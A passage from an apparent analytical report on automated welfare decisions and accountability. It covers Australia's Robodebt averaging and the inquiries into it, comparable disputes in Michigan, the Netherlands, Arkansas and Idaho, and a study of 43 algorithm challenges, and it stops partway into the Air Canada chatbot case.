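Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and counts her as earning $1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no job. That is $850 over the limit, so it calculates that Centrelink should have paid her $425 less in each fortnight on benefit. She owes nothing, but is given a false debt of 13 × $425 = $5,525, which the penalty would bring to $6,077.50.

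If the employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have spread the $26,000 over 13 fortnights and found no overpayment. But employers only had to state the financial year. Even exact dates would not have helped a waiter whose shifts varied from week to week, because averaging is accurate only for steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, points out on Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. Human Services had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient agreed that the average matched their real income.

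### What recipients had to prove

To avoid the debt, the woman in the example would have to show what she earned each fortnight, up to five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or would not help, and some recipients did not want a former boss to learn they had been on benefits.

A recipient also had to know that Human Services had contacted her, and it wrote to the addresses it had on file, which were often years old. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had reason to expect that most debts would be raised against people who hadn't replied. Replying could also lead to a debt. If a recipient truthfully confirmed that she had earned $26,000 that year, the software would spread the money over the whole year, and nobody warned her of this. By 27 January 2017, 99,404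 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had been through the online system.

The debt notice did not explain the calculation. She could see that Centrelink wanted $5,525 but not that it had assumed she earned $1,000 a fortnight while unemployed, so she could not easily identify the mistake she had to rebut. People who did owe money also had difficulty finding out how much and why.

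Staff were in a poor position to help. Officials had left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online, and told compliance officers to direct recipients to the website. The law still allowed officers to demand pay records from an employer, but the new process no longer required them to do so before raising a debt. The University of Queensland's *How to avoid algorithmic decision-making mistakes* (2022) describes the result as checking being shifted from Centrelink staff to the people whose money was at stake.

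Other faults came from haste. Nobody had tested the screens on users before the national launch. The system sometimes counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match two versions of an employer's name, and sometimes deleted income people had already declared. Human Services was supposed to exempt some vulnerable recipients or give them extra help, but Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the markers on their files often lapsed.

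Officials had given equally little thought to whether the law allowed them to make these demands. The letters told recipients "You need to tell us" without relying on any provision that let the department require information. The penalty was based on the assumption that the recipient had failed to report a change in income, which an average income figure cannot establish. The woman in the example had reported correctly every time.

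### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

By January 2017 the scheme's defects were public. The Australian Council of Social Service had written to the minister in December 2016 to explain how averaging produced false debts, and newspapers had reported dozens of wrong debts and the suicide of a young man. The Royal Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers attacked the critics and insisted that the method of assessing income had not changed.

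Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Several tribunal members set debts aside, ruling that averaging alone could not prove what a person had earned. The law required the government to give due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, and it could appeal to a higher tier of the tribunal if it disagreed. Human Services neither gave these decisions due regard nor appealed them. It followed the tribunal's directions in the individual case by looking for other evidence of that person's income, but it kept averaging everyone else's income.

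Other recipients had little chance of learning about these rulings. Justice Kyrou explained in a 2024 speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Federal Court of Australia), that the tribunal's first tier heard cases in private, with the applicant as the only party present, and did not publish its decisions. The rulings did not always reach senior officials either. The woman who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a major 2017 ruling against the debts, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). So even if one recipient won her appeal, thousands of people with the same false debt would have to start from the beginning.

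The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, could have examined the averaging rule for everybody. He opened an investigation in January 2017 and doubted whether the rule was lawful, but he accepted officials' explanations. In April he reported that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the legislation, and ministers cited his report against critics for more than two years. The Ombudsman was a proper forum in Bovens's sense, but his judgment rested on a misleading account.

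In 2018, one tribunal member declared averaging unlawful, relying on an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former member of the tribunal. The decision prompted the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, to consult the law firm Clayton Utz. In August 2018, the firm advised in a draft that the department could not use averaged tax data to determine entitlement. Officials never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

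Two court cases in 2019 ended the practice. In the first, *Masterton*, the government's own lawyers warned that no statute allowed it to assume that a person's income had been steady. Human Services responded by recalculating Masterton's debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling. It also sought advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior legal officer, who confirmed in September that averaged data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that averaged data could not establish a debt. On 19 November 2019 the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaged data.

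Recipients began a class action the same day. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised the government that it was bound to lose the claim for repayment, and the government agreed to refund the money. The Royal Commission reports refunds of $746 million to about 381,000 people and says $1.751 billion in debts was written off in total. The $1.751 billion probably includes debts that people had already repaid. *Accountability and justice*, a 2022 report, estimates that the government raised $1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The amounts for repaid, partly repaid and unpaid debts in Information Age's *Robodebt a massive failure of government automation* add up to $1.763 billion.

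The Federal Court approved a settlement of the class action in June 2021, which added $112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025, after the Royal Commission had uncovered new evidence, the government agreed to pay a further $475 million. Ministers had adopted the scheme to save money, but estimates of its final cost to the government range from $565 million in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) to a net $3 billion in a case study on Roger Clarke's Web-Site.

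### Who answered for it

Lawyers at Social Services had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging might not be consistent with the law. In February 2015 officials warned two ministers, including Scott Morrison, the social services minister and later prime minister, that the plan would need new legislation. Morrison told the two departments to develop the proposal along with the necessary legal changes. But the version sent to the Cabinet's spending committee in March did not mention averaging. It stated that the scheme needed no legislation and would not change how officials assessed income.

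Nine years later, in 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. An employer has little power over people who have already left, and the Royal Commission had recommended changing the law to allow disciplinary declarations against former staff.

The Royal Commission also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) in a sealed chapter of its report. The NACC at first decided to take no action. Its inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six, and Geoffrey Nettle, a retired High Court judge, reconsidered the matter and recommended an investigation. The NACC held 35 days of private hearings and published its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), on 11 March. The report found that two retired officials had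 engaged in serious corrupt conduct.

The commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officers of Social Services in February 2015, while the two departments were preparing the Cabinet proposal. He told two of them that the revised plan would not involve averaging, although he knew and intended that automatic averaging would be central to it. He also removed references to averaging from the draft and added a statement that the way income was assessed would not change. The commission did not find that he had intended to mislead the Cabinet committee, because colleagues might by then have persuaded him that the plan was lawful without new legislation.

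The commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled, or attempted to mislead, the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation. When he asked for any legal advice on averaging, she left the 2014 advice out of the reply. A week later, she approved a second reply containing three statements she knew were misleading: that Human Services had revised its use of averaging to meet her department's concerns, that her department had therefore dropped its view that the scheme needed legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The commission cleared her of misleading the Ombudsman at an earlier meeting, where she had not mentioned the advice, because that meeting was only to plan the investigation.

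The commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four: Morrison; Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services; Annette Musolino, its chief lawyer; and Catherine Halbert, a senior official at Social Services. It referred nobody for prosecution. Withnell and Wilson had made important admissions in the private hearings, but a criminal court could not use that testimony against them, and the remaining evidence was too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The commission could make its own findings on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard.

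The commission's reasons for clearing Morrison illustrate the problem of many hands. His department had sent the committee 51 proposals that year. Ministers worked mainly from short summaries, in meetings that could last six hours, and relied on senior officials to state whether a proposal needed legislation. The commission accepted that a minister was ultimately responsible for what he presented to Cabinet, but did not think Morrison should have realised the document was misleading. That standard is fair for judging a person's honesty but much too low for judging how a minister runs a department, because it would excuse a minister who had received a written warning about the law in February and did not ask in March how officials had dealt with it.

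Withnell and Wilson each had real control over the misleading statements, so neither was a moral crumple zone in Elish's sense. Both findings concern what officials told other officials, and the commission did not find anyone corrupt for sending false debts to the public. It agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but held that this was not necessarily corruption. Recipients got their money back because the debts had no legal basis, without having to prove that anyone had been dishonest.

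### What the inquiries can establish

Both inquiries could compel evidence, so they could trace a decision through the files almost hour by hour. At 11 a.m. on 23 February 2017, an official at Social Services circulated a draft reply to the Ombudsman that mentioned both the 2014 legal advice and more favourable advice from 2017. At 4.21 p.m. a colleague sent the Ombudsman's office a reply that mentioned only the 2017 advice. None of the people likely to have removed the 2014 advice could remember who had done it. Wilson eventually conceded that she probably had. The emails show that the advice was removed, but the finding about who removed it depends heavily on her concession and on inference.

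The Royal Commission concluded that Halbert had made representations to the Ombudsman that she knew were false. The anti-corruption commission, which had most of the same documents and questioned the witnesses again, thought she might have written them honestly, because she did not know what the two departments had agreed in 2015. Both inquiries accepted that two officials at Human Services sincerely believed the new averaging was no different in principle from the old. The evidence of what the departments did is therefore much stronger than the evidence of how many people understood that it was unlawful.

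Neither inquiry could establish how Robodebt would have turned out with more staff, but an early version of the scheme allows a rough comparison. In 2015, before the online system existed, Human Services staff handled the cases but already used the same unsound method, raising debts from tax figures against anyone who did not respond. The method was simple arithmetic, with no machine learning, and AIhub argues that this simplicity made the harm predictable.

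With automation, a false assumption that might have affected some of the 20,000 files reviewed each year instead reached up to 20,000 people a week, and errors accumulated faster than appeals could correct them. Automation also made it easy to put the burden of proof on recipients. A compliance officer needed hours to get pay records from an employer, whereas the software could raise a debt with almost no work when a recipient didn't respond. The predicted savings depended on shifting the burden of proof, but the designers chose to shift it, in effect exercising system-level discretion. They could have programmed the same software to find discrepancies and leave the rest to staff, or to close a case when nobody could prove a debt.

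The Australian Academy of the Humanities suggests that staff following the same procedure could have made the same miscalculations, but more slowly and perhaps with more room for people to contest them. That seems right, although many of the staff who remained knew of the complaints and the tribunal rulings, and the averaging continued. The Royal Commission regarded removing people from the process as a key factor in the harm, according to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*. A caseworker who phoned the woman in the example would have quickly learned that she had lost her job halfway through the year, but the call would have protected her only if the caseworker had been free to act on that information.

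Officials, not computers, caused the worst failures of accountability. They took averaging out of the Cabinet proposal, withheld legal advice from the Ombudsman and disregarded the tribunal, and they could have done the same to protect a scheme run on paper. Robodebt therefore offers little evidence about the accuracy of AI, but it is good evidence that individual appeals cannot control an automated rule when the agency treats each defeat as an isolated error. This problem would be just as serious if a machine-learning model had produced the rule.

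### Reform by late 2026

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear route to review, departments should explain in plain language where they use automation, and independent experts should be able to inspect the rules and algorithms. It also proposed creating a body to audit such systems and requiring important first-tier tribunal rulings on social security to be published. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

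The government has moved fastest on candour between officials. The prime minister's department told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that, by February 2026, the government had implemented the recommendations on budget proposals and on dealings with the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission had asked for every new proposal to state whether it needs a change in the law and to include any legal advice on that question. It had also asked for department heads to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman. These measures would have made it harder for Withnell and Wilson to act as they did. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* addresses how agencies should respond to tribunal rulings.

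Reform of automated decisions themselves has been much slower. The Attorney-General's Department held a public consultation on a legal framework from November 2024 to January 2025, described in the Attorney-General’s Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Officials who draft legislation do have a new instruction. Under the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority from Parliament. This settles whether a computer may decide, but a properly authorised computer can still apply a bad formula. (Whether a computer-generated letter counts as a decision at all is a separate question, which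 Australian courts have considered.)

Agencies have not become much more open about automation either, and people cannot object to an automated rule if they do not know it exists. In January 2026, the information commissioner reported that only four of the 23 agencies it examined with legal authority to automate decisions disclosed on their websites that they did so. None had published a policy on how it used the technology.

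The government has since extended automation to decisions that require more judgment than Robodebt's arithmetic. Since November 2025, a compulsory tool has set the level of support older people receive at home, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors cannot override it, even when it assigns a lower level of support to someone whose health has worsened. iTnews reported that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review by July 2026. The Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment, but the lower house had not yet voted on it.

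Another bill, on disability support, proposed letting computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that it would also make automated decisions harder to review. Parliament passed a version of the bill in August, according to *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026).

On 7 September 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill to enact the Royal Commission's two recommendations on automation, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. The bill would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and, with some exceptions, leave discretionary judgments to people, according to a summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). An article reproduced as Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*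 (2026) reported that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is still preparing its own safeguards.

In October the employment department confirmed that it would resume some of the most severe automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of errors in the IT system and failures to apply the law correctly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported that the department promised software changes and better staff training. Welfare advocates replied that the department had not shown how it dealt with the unlawful decisions.

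## Other contested systems, and a comparison of 43 disputes

### Averaging in Michigan

Michigan was averaging income the way Robodebt did before Australia adopted the method. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared what people on unemployment benefit had declared with what employers had reported. If an employer reported only a quarterly total, the software could average it over the weeks, producing the same kind of false result as Robodebt.

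MiDAS went further than Robodebt by also determining whether a discrepancy was fraud. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped using when they found work, and recorded fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a false finding of a $1,000 overpayment could become a debt of $5,000 before interest.

The agency later re-examined 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made without human involvement, and concluded that 93% were wrong. By common estimates, the state falsely accused about 40,000 people. Many found out only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, after the 30-day appeal period had ended.

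They eventually got their case heard in court by invoking due process, the constitutional principle that the state may not take a person's property without fair notice and a chance to be heard. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that they could sue the state for damages. The state then settled the class action for $20 million.

### Two faults in Dutch childcare benefits

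The Netherlands pays working parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded repayment from thousands of parents. Pi and colleagues, who include the affair in their comparison of 43 disputes, report that the authority's algorithm treated dual or foreign nationality as a risk factor. A high risk score made an official more likely to examine a parent's file.

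The algorithm influenced who came under suspicion, but a separate all-or-nothing rule determined how much they lost. If a mother received €12,000 for a year in which her own share of the cost was €1,500, and she could prove that she had paid only €1,200 of it, the authority would demand back the whole €12,000 because of the unproven €300. Removing nationality from the algorithm would have ended one form of discrimination, but any parent it selected would still have faced the same demand.

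Parents who appealed got little help from the courts, where judges accepted the all-or-nothing rule until the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandoned it in October 2019. The Dutch authority could point to years of rulings in its favour, whereas Australian officials had ignored a tribunal that ruled against them. A parliamentary inquiry followed, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Rutte's party won the election two months later, and he led the next government.

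Redress has taken longer than the scheme itself lasted. By the end of 2025 the government had assessed all 69,000-plus applications, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. Every parent it recognised as a victim received at least €30,000, and the average was €40,400. In March 2026 the government expected the whole operation to cost at most €11.6 billion, according to its answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), reproduced on berthub.eu.

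More than 20,000 parents have claimed for further losses, such as income or a house. The committee that first handled these claims would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish them, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a July letter to parliament. The government has opened faster routes and aims to compensate everyone by the end of 2027, but one of those routes had produced only about 75 signed settlements in its first six months. Parents who want an individual calculation because the standard amounts do not cover their losses must show that the affair caused those losses and how large they were.

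The courts have had trouble speeding this up. Dutch law lets a judge order an agency to pay a penalty for each late decision, but in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these payments were no longer an effective incentive. In Bovens's terms, the forum could still impose consequences, but those consequences no longer affected the actor's conduct.

It is also unclear how many parents the authority wronged. The newspaper *NRC* reported in 2026 that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. Much of the dispute concerns parents whose allowance the authority had stopped because they had not replied to its letters. The redress office could treat such a parent as a victim if the authority could not show that it had written to her first. The state secretary responsible for redress called the newspaper's account incorrect and incomplete, because the mailing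 records show only that a standard letter went out, not how the parent responded. She said that a reliable answer would require reassessing every parent, which she refused to do because it would cause them great distress. Her refusal is defensible, but it makes the number of recognised victims an uncertain measure of the number of wrong decisions.

### Home care by formula in Arkansas

Medicaid, the US public health programme for people on low incomes, pays for carers who help disabled people at home. Nurses in Arkansas used to judge how many hours of care each person needed. The state's Department of Human Services replaced their judgment with a scoring tool called RUGS, which sorted people into groups by their answers in an assessment and gave each group a set number of hours. Pi and colleagues report that nearly half the recipients had their hours cut sharply in 2016.

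Recipients sued with the help of legal aid lawyers. Evidence the state had to hand over showed that the algorithm ignored some conditions and gave people too few hours of care. A federal court ruled that the state had violated due process, and a state court invalidated the algorithm in a separate case. Arkansas replaced it in 2019 with another tool, ARIA. Litigation continued until 2023, when the state agreed to pay damages and to explain any future cut in detail. Pi and colleagues count the dispute as closed after seven years, though Arkansas could still use a tool to assess recipients' care.

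### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme sets an annual budget for each adult with a developmental disability who lives outside an institution. About 3,600 people were taking part when a federal judge ruled on the budget formula. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) explains how the formula worked. An assessor visited the person, ticked boxes on a six-page form about needs such as feeding and mobility, and typed the answers into a computer. The software started from a fixed sum and adjusted it for each answer. For one woman, K.C., the 2011–12 budget started at $24,476.75. The software took off $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before further adjustments.

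That year the state cut some people's budgets by as much as 42%, according to the complaint quoted by Courthouse News. The notices included no reason for the cuts. When a group of 12 residents asked, officials replied that the formula was a trade secret, exempt from the public records law. The Associated Press (2016) reported that officials later offered to show the group the formula under a confidentiality agreement, but the residents refused and continued with a lawsuit. Accepting would probably have helped them with their own budgets, but it would not have helped the thousands of other people subject to the formula.

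The trade-secret claim made it almost impossible to argue that the formula was wrong, since nobody outside the department could examine it. The residents' lawyers, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho, argued instead that the state was taking away benefits without giving people a meaningful chance to object. They could make this argument without knowing how the formula worked, and the secrecy was itself evidence that their clients could not challenge the cuts.

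The argument succeeded. According to the ACLU of Idaho's page *K.W. v. Armstrong*, an injunction stopped the cuts and required the state to publish its formulas. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015. The ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights* says the injunction restored about $30 million of assistance a year.

Once the lawyers had access to the records, they could also challenge the formula's accuracy. The department had started with 3,512 people's records and discarded about 1,300 as clearly wrong. Many of the rest had identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible figures, such as a personal budget of $24 million. The statistical software could use only 733, about a fifth of the original set. One region was under-represented. The department knew it should recalculate the formula every year but had never done so, and it had never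 checked how many people received too little. Its own staff estimated that the budget was inadequate for 10% to 15% of participants.

The appeal process was not a reliable way to correct these errors. One of two managers first reviewed the file and could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that neither the legislature nor the department had defined. Managers gave no reasons when they turned someone down. Almost 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and the department did not pay anyone specifically to help with an appeal. The department also would not allow the assessor's scoring booklet into the hearing, because a publisher owned the copyright. A few points in that booklet could change a budget by thousands of dollars, but a participant who found a mistake in it could not prove it to the hearing officer.

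In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the appeal process violated due process. He held that the department had to define its standards in writing, give reasons for refusals, let people use the booklet and find each of them a competent helper. He also ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it deprived people of their property arbitrarily. The dispute had begun over inadequate notices and grew to include the quality of the data. The experts disagreed about how to repair the formula, and Winmill told the two sides to work out a plan together instead of writing a new formula himself.

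### The unfinished settlement

The parties settled, and the judge approved the agreement in January 2017. Idaho promised a new budget tool, with a target of 2019. It missed that target and then a court deadline of June 2022. In March 2025, Judge Winmill held the department in civil contempt, meaning it had disobeyed a court order without an adequate excuse (US District Court for the District of Idaho, *Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025).

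The main cause of the delay was another secret, the manual for the Supports Intensity Scale, a new assessment Idaho had chosen. Its publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the manual. The department was willing to share it, but asked the court to uphold the restriction because it feared losing the contract. A magistrate judge ruled that withholding the manual "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", as the ACLU of Idaho (2023) reported. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho, which had to look for a different assessment.

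Winmill disagreed with the claimants that the department had gambled on a secret method, because a working group that included their lawyers had compared three assessments before the department chose this one, and nobody seems to have foreseen the problem. But he faulted the department for deciding by itself to wait until the federal Medicaid agency's conditions for introducing the new tool during the pandemic expired in 2024. It did not look for money to run the old and new assessments together, or ask the court to extend the deadline.

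Winmill imposed a light sanction, ordering the department to pay for one year of monitoring by the claimants' lawyers. He refused to rewrite the interim rules as the claimants wanted, because that would probably delay the new tool further. After more than 13 years on the case, he wrote that federal courts "aren't at their best" when they supervise the reform of a whole state agency. He had already appointed a special master, an outside expert who helps the parties carry out a settlement and reports to the judge. The claimants' lawyers explained in the ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) that she must also consult the people who use the services.

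In January 2026 the state was still looking for a new method. The department had gone "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). That spring, lawmakers cut $21.8 million from payments to companies that support disabled people in daily life, the people the settlement was supposed to protect. The cut reversed part of a 2022 increase. Some lawmakers justified it by arguing that the money had been meant for expanded services and the new budget tool, which had not materialised, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

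In the meantime, participants' budgets are protected at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. A court can forbid a bad formula much more easily than it can get an agency to build a good one. That is a more plausible explanation for the delay than simple stalling, because every year of delay obliges the state to keep paying the higher budgets.

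### How the 43 disputes were chosen and coded

Pi and colleagues compared the Dutch, Arkansas and Idaho cases with 40 others, including disputes over exam grades, facial recognition and copyright. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, for words such as "lawsuit", "petition" and "strike", and got 296 results. They added cases from news reports and from two earlier studies of harmful incidents and of institutions' decisions to discontinue algorithms. They stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new kinds of challenge, response or outcome.

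One researcher coded all 43 cases from news reports, official statements and legal documents, and two others each independently coded half. They disagreed on 12 cases, mostly because the first coder had missed some evidence, and settled these by discussion. This is a sensible way to build a typology, but some of the codes are doubtful, so the categories are more useful than any count based on them. The study lists Idaho's formula as abandoned, with the dispute continuing, although the judge described the old tool as still in use in 2025. It lists a wage dispute at McDonald's as resolved in the year it began, but its summary of the case describes the proceedings as ongoing.

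The study distinguishes four kinds of challenger:

- **Affected individuals** usually act after a personal loss, by complaining or suing.
- **Public-interest groups** support such people, or act for the public when the harm is spread too widely for one person to sue.
- **Professional bodies, unions and employees** often object before any harm has occurred, as Google staff did over military contracts.
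- **Regulators** normally hold power over an institution, but the study counts them as challengers when they cannot enforce their decisions. European authorities have fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI €95.7 million, and it has largely avoided paying by arguing that it is outside their jurisdiction.

The first two kinds worked together in all three welfare cases. In the Dutch affair, oversight bodies joined them.

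### Six institutional responses

In this sample, denials of responsibility came mainly from companies. Air Canada blamed its chatbot, and the software company Workday blamed the employers who used its hiring tools. The researchers recorded no such denial in the three welfare cases, probably because a benefits agency can hardly deny that it decides benefits. Idaho did blame its delay partly on the publisher, the federal government and the claimants, and Winmill accepted part of that account.

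Institutions also deny or downplay the harm. Arkansas officials pointed out that some people had received more hours, although nearly half had lost a great deal. Idaho produced statistics showing the average participant spent less than their budget. Winmill replied that an average could be accurate while hundreds of people had too little to live on.

A more direct tactic is to restrict who may bring a challenge, or where. Arkansas argued that recipients had to complete the department's appeal process before going to court, but the state's Supreme Court rejected this. Idaho argued in 2025 that nobody could hold it in contempt because no court order had adopted the settlement. The judge found that he had approved the order aloud in 2017 but forgotten to sign it, and he corrected the oversight.

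Some institutions defend an algorithm by comparing it with people. Arkansas called its tool "much more objective" than human assessors, who could be prone to favouritism. Pi and colleagues classify this as a strategy for resisting accountability, but the claim may also be true, since human staff can be unfair too, as were the Dutch officials who gave women smaller student grants. An agency should be free to argue that its system is better than the staff it replaced, provided it supplies figures that others can check. The researchers put praising the system while blaming its human operators in the same category. After facial recognition contributed to the false arrest of a pregnant woman, for example, Detroit's police chief blamed "poor investigative work". The researchers acknowledge that operators are sometimes at fault, but they also see a risk of creating a moral crumple zone.

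Idaho's trade-secret claim is an obvious example of secrecy, and a Houston school district made a similar claim against teachers who wanted to examine the formula that rated them. Both public bodies relied on confidentiality while making decisions about people's income or care. Secrecy can also result from a purchase, as with Idaho's second secret, which belonged to the assessment's publisher. The department would have avoided years of litigation if it had asked whether claimants could see the manual before choosing the assessment.

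The last response is concession and delay. Arkansas made exceptions for individual plaintiffs and restored lost benefits while resisting an audit of the whole system. Australia similarly recalculated one person's debt while continuing to average everyone else's income. The study calls this response "strategic" in Idaho as well, but the contempt ruling there does not fully support that label. Winmill found that the department had made serious efforts and described its main defence as a close call. Public documents can establish that an institution was late, but they are weaker evidence that the delay was deliberate.

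The courts rejected most of the legal defences in the welfare cases, but only after claimants had spent years and a great deal of money fighting them. In Idaho, the lawyers' fees for the first four years came to $400,234, which the court ordered the state to pay.

### What shaped the outcomes

Pi and colleagues identify five factors that affected whether a challenge gained or lost momentum. The first is whether people can see the harm and trace it to a particular institution. A person whose care is cut by a third knows whom to blame, whereas thousands of job applicants rejected by many employers may not know that those employers all used the same software. Coalitions and publicity also help, largely by putting pressure on an institution to act.

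The third factor is how hard it would be for the institution to give in, including whether it has an alternative ready. When an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British A-level grades in 2020, the government could go back to teachers' assessments within days. Idaho needed a new assessment, a new formula and federal approval. This probably explains more of the difference in speed than the strength of either campaign does.

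Fourth, somebody has to be able to enforce the result. Fifth, the way challengers define the problem affects what they can win. The Idaho claimants reached the formula by complaining about procedure, and the Houston teachers used the same approach to win a settlement that stopped the district from dismissing them over scores they could not challenge. Pi and colleagues therefore advise challengers to base their case on procedural rights, so they don't have to argue on the institution's technical terms. This is good advice where the constitution protects a benefit as property, as in the United States, but less useful for people without a comparable right to a hearing.

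The researchers argue that strength in one factor cannot make up for weakness in another, and that the importance of each factor changes over time. In Idaho, harm to identifiable people mattered most at the beginning, and enforcement after the settlement. They also found that remedies for individuals and changes to the system can come at different times. Idaho's participants got their money back long before there was a new tool, while the chatbot company Character.AI restricted under-18s before any court had decided a family's claim.

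These explanations are plausible, but the researchers formed them after learning how each dispute had developed and have not tested them on new cases. With five overlapping factors and only 43 very different disputes, nobody can separate the effect of publicity, for example, from that of a cheap alternative. The factors are best used as a checklist for people planning a challenge, but they cannot predict its chances of success.

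### What scandals leave out

The most serious limitation, as with official inquiries, is selection. The 43 cases come partly from a database of failures and partly from earlier research on systems that institutions had abandoned. By the study's own coding, 16 of the 43 disputes ended with the institution abandoning something, but this share doesn't show how often public pressure leads institutions to abandon algorithms. The study is also not a complete list of scandals, since it omits both Robodebt and MiDAS.

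One system in the sample did improve before it went into use. Missouri's health department published a new algorithm for deciding who qualified for Medicaid services and invited comments. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systematic errors, and the department delayed the launch. By October 2024 it had switched to the new algorithm, and fewer people lost coverage than early projections had suggested, though some still did and legal services continue to help them. Missouri's critics could examine the rules before anyone lost care because of them, whereas critics in Idaho had to go to court after the cuts to find out what the rules were.

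New Zealand dropped a system before using it. In 2012 its government proposed a model to predict which children were at risk of abuse. Researchers and the public raised ethical objections, a minister stopped a planned study of the model, and the government chose teams of professionals instead. Dropping the model avoided the risk of false accusations, but it also means nobody knows whether the model would have protected children better than the teams did.

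A withdrawal does not prove that a system was bad, either. New Zealand's health service ordered surgical waiting lists with a scoring tool that took ethnicity into account to offset existing inequalities. Critics called it discriminatory. A review found the tool ethically justifiable, but the health service announced in August 2024 that it would stop using it. In a list of outcomes, the tool appears as an abandoned algorithm, and so does RUGS, which a court had invalidated.

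Systems that cause little trouble rarely attract this much attention. Computers were already making most Dutch child-benefit decisions during the years of the childcare affair, without a scandal on that scale. This counts against the idea that automating benefits inevitably leads to disaster, though it does not show that the decisions were right, because people may not notice or report small errors. To estimate how often such systems fail, researchers would need a list of them compiled before anyone knew how they had turned out, and would then need to check a random sample of decisions from each.

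Even within one scandal, the error rate depends on which decisions someone examines. Idaho's staff estimated that the formula gave 10% to 15% of participants too little. But when the department still allowed people to ask for human reconsideration, it raised 62% of the budgets it reviewed. Both figures could be right. If 500 of the 3,600 participants had asked and 62% had succeeded, 310 people, or less than 9% of the programme, would have received more money. The Michigan figure of 93% likewise covers only the fraud findings that software made alone, so it does not measure MiDAS's error rate across all unemployment claims.

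## Court rulings on what an institution's AI said or decided

In Idaho and Arkansas, judges had to decide whether a state could cut people's benefits with a formula they could not check. Other courts have faced two narrower questions. One is whether an institution must stand by what its AI system tells people. The other is whether a machine's output counts as a decision, which matters because people can often challenge only a decision. (Whether an AI system can hold public office is a different matter, on which Albania's Constitutional Court has ruled.)

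### An airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, a discount for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page where the airline said it gave no discount after the trip. Moffatt booked a flight out for 794.98 Canadian dollars and later one back for $845.38, and applied for the refund within a week.

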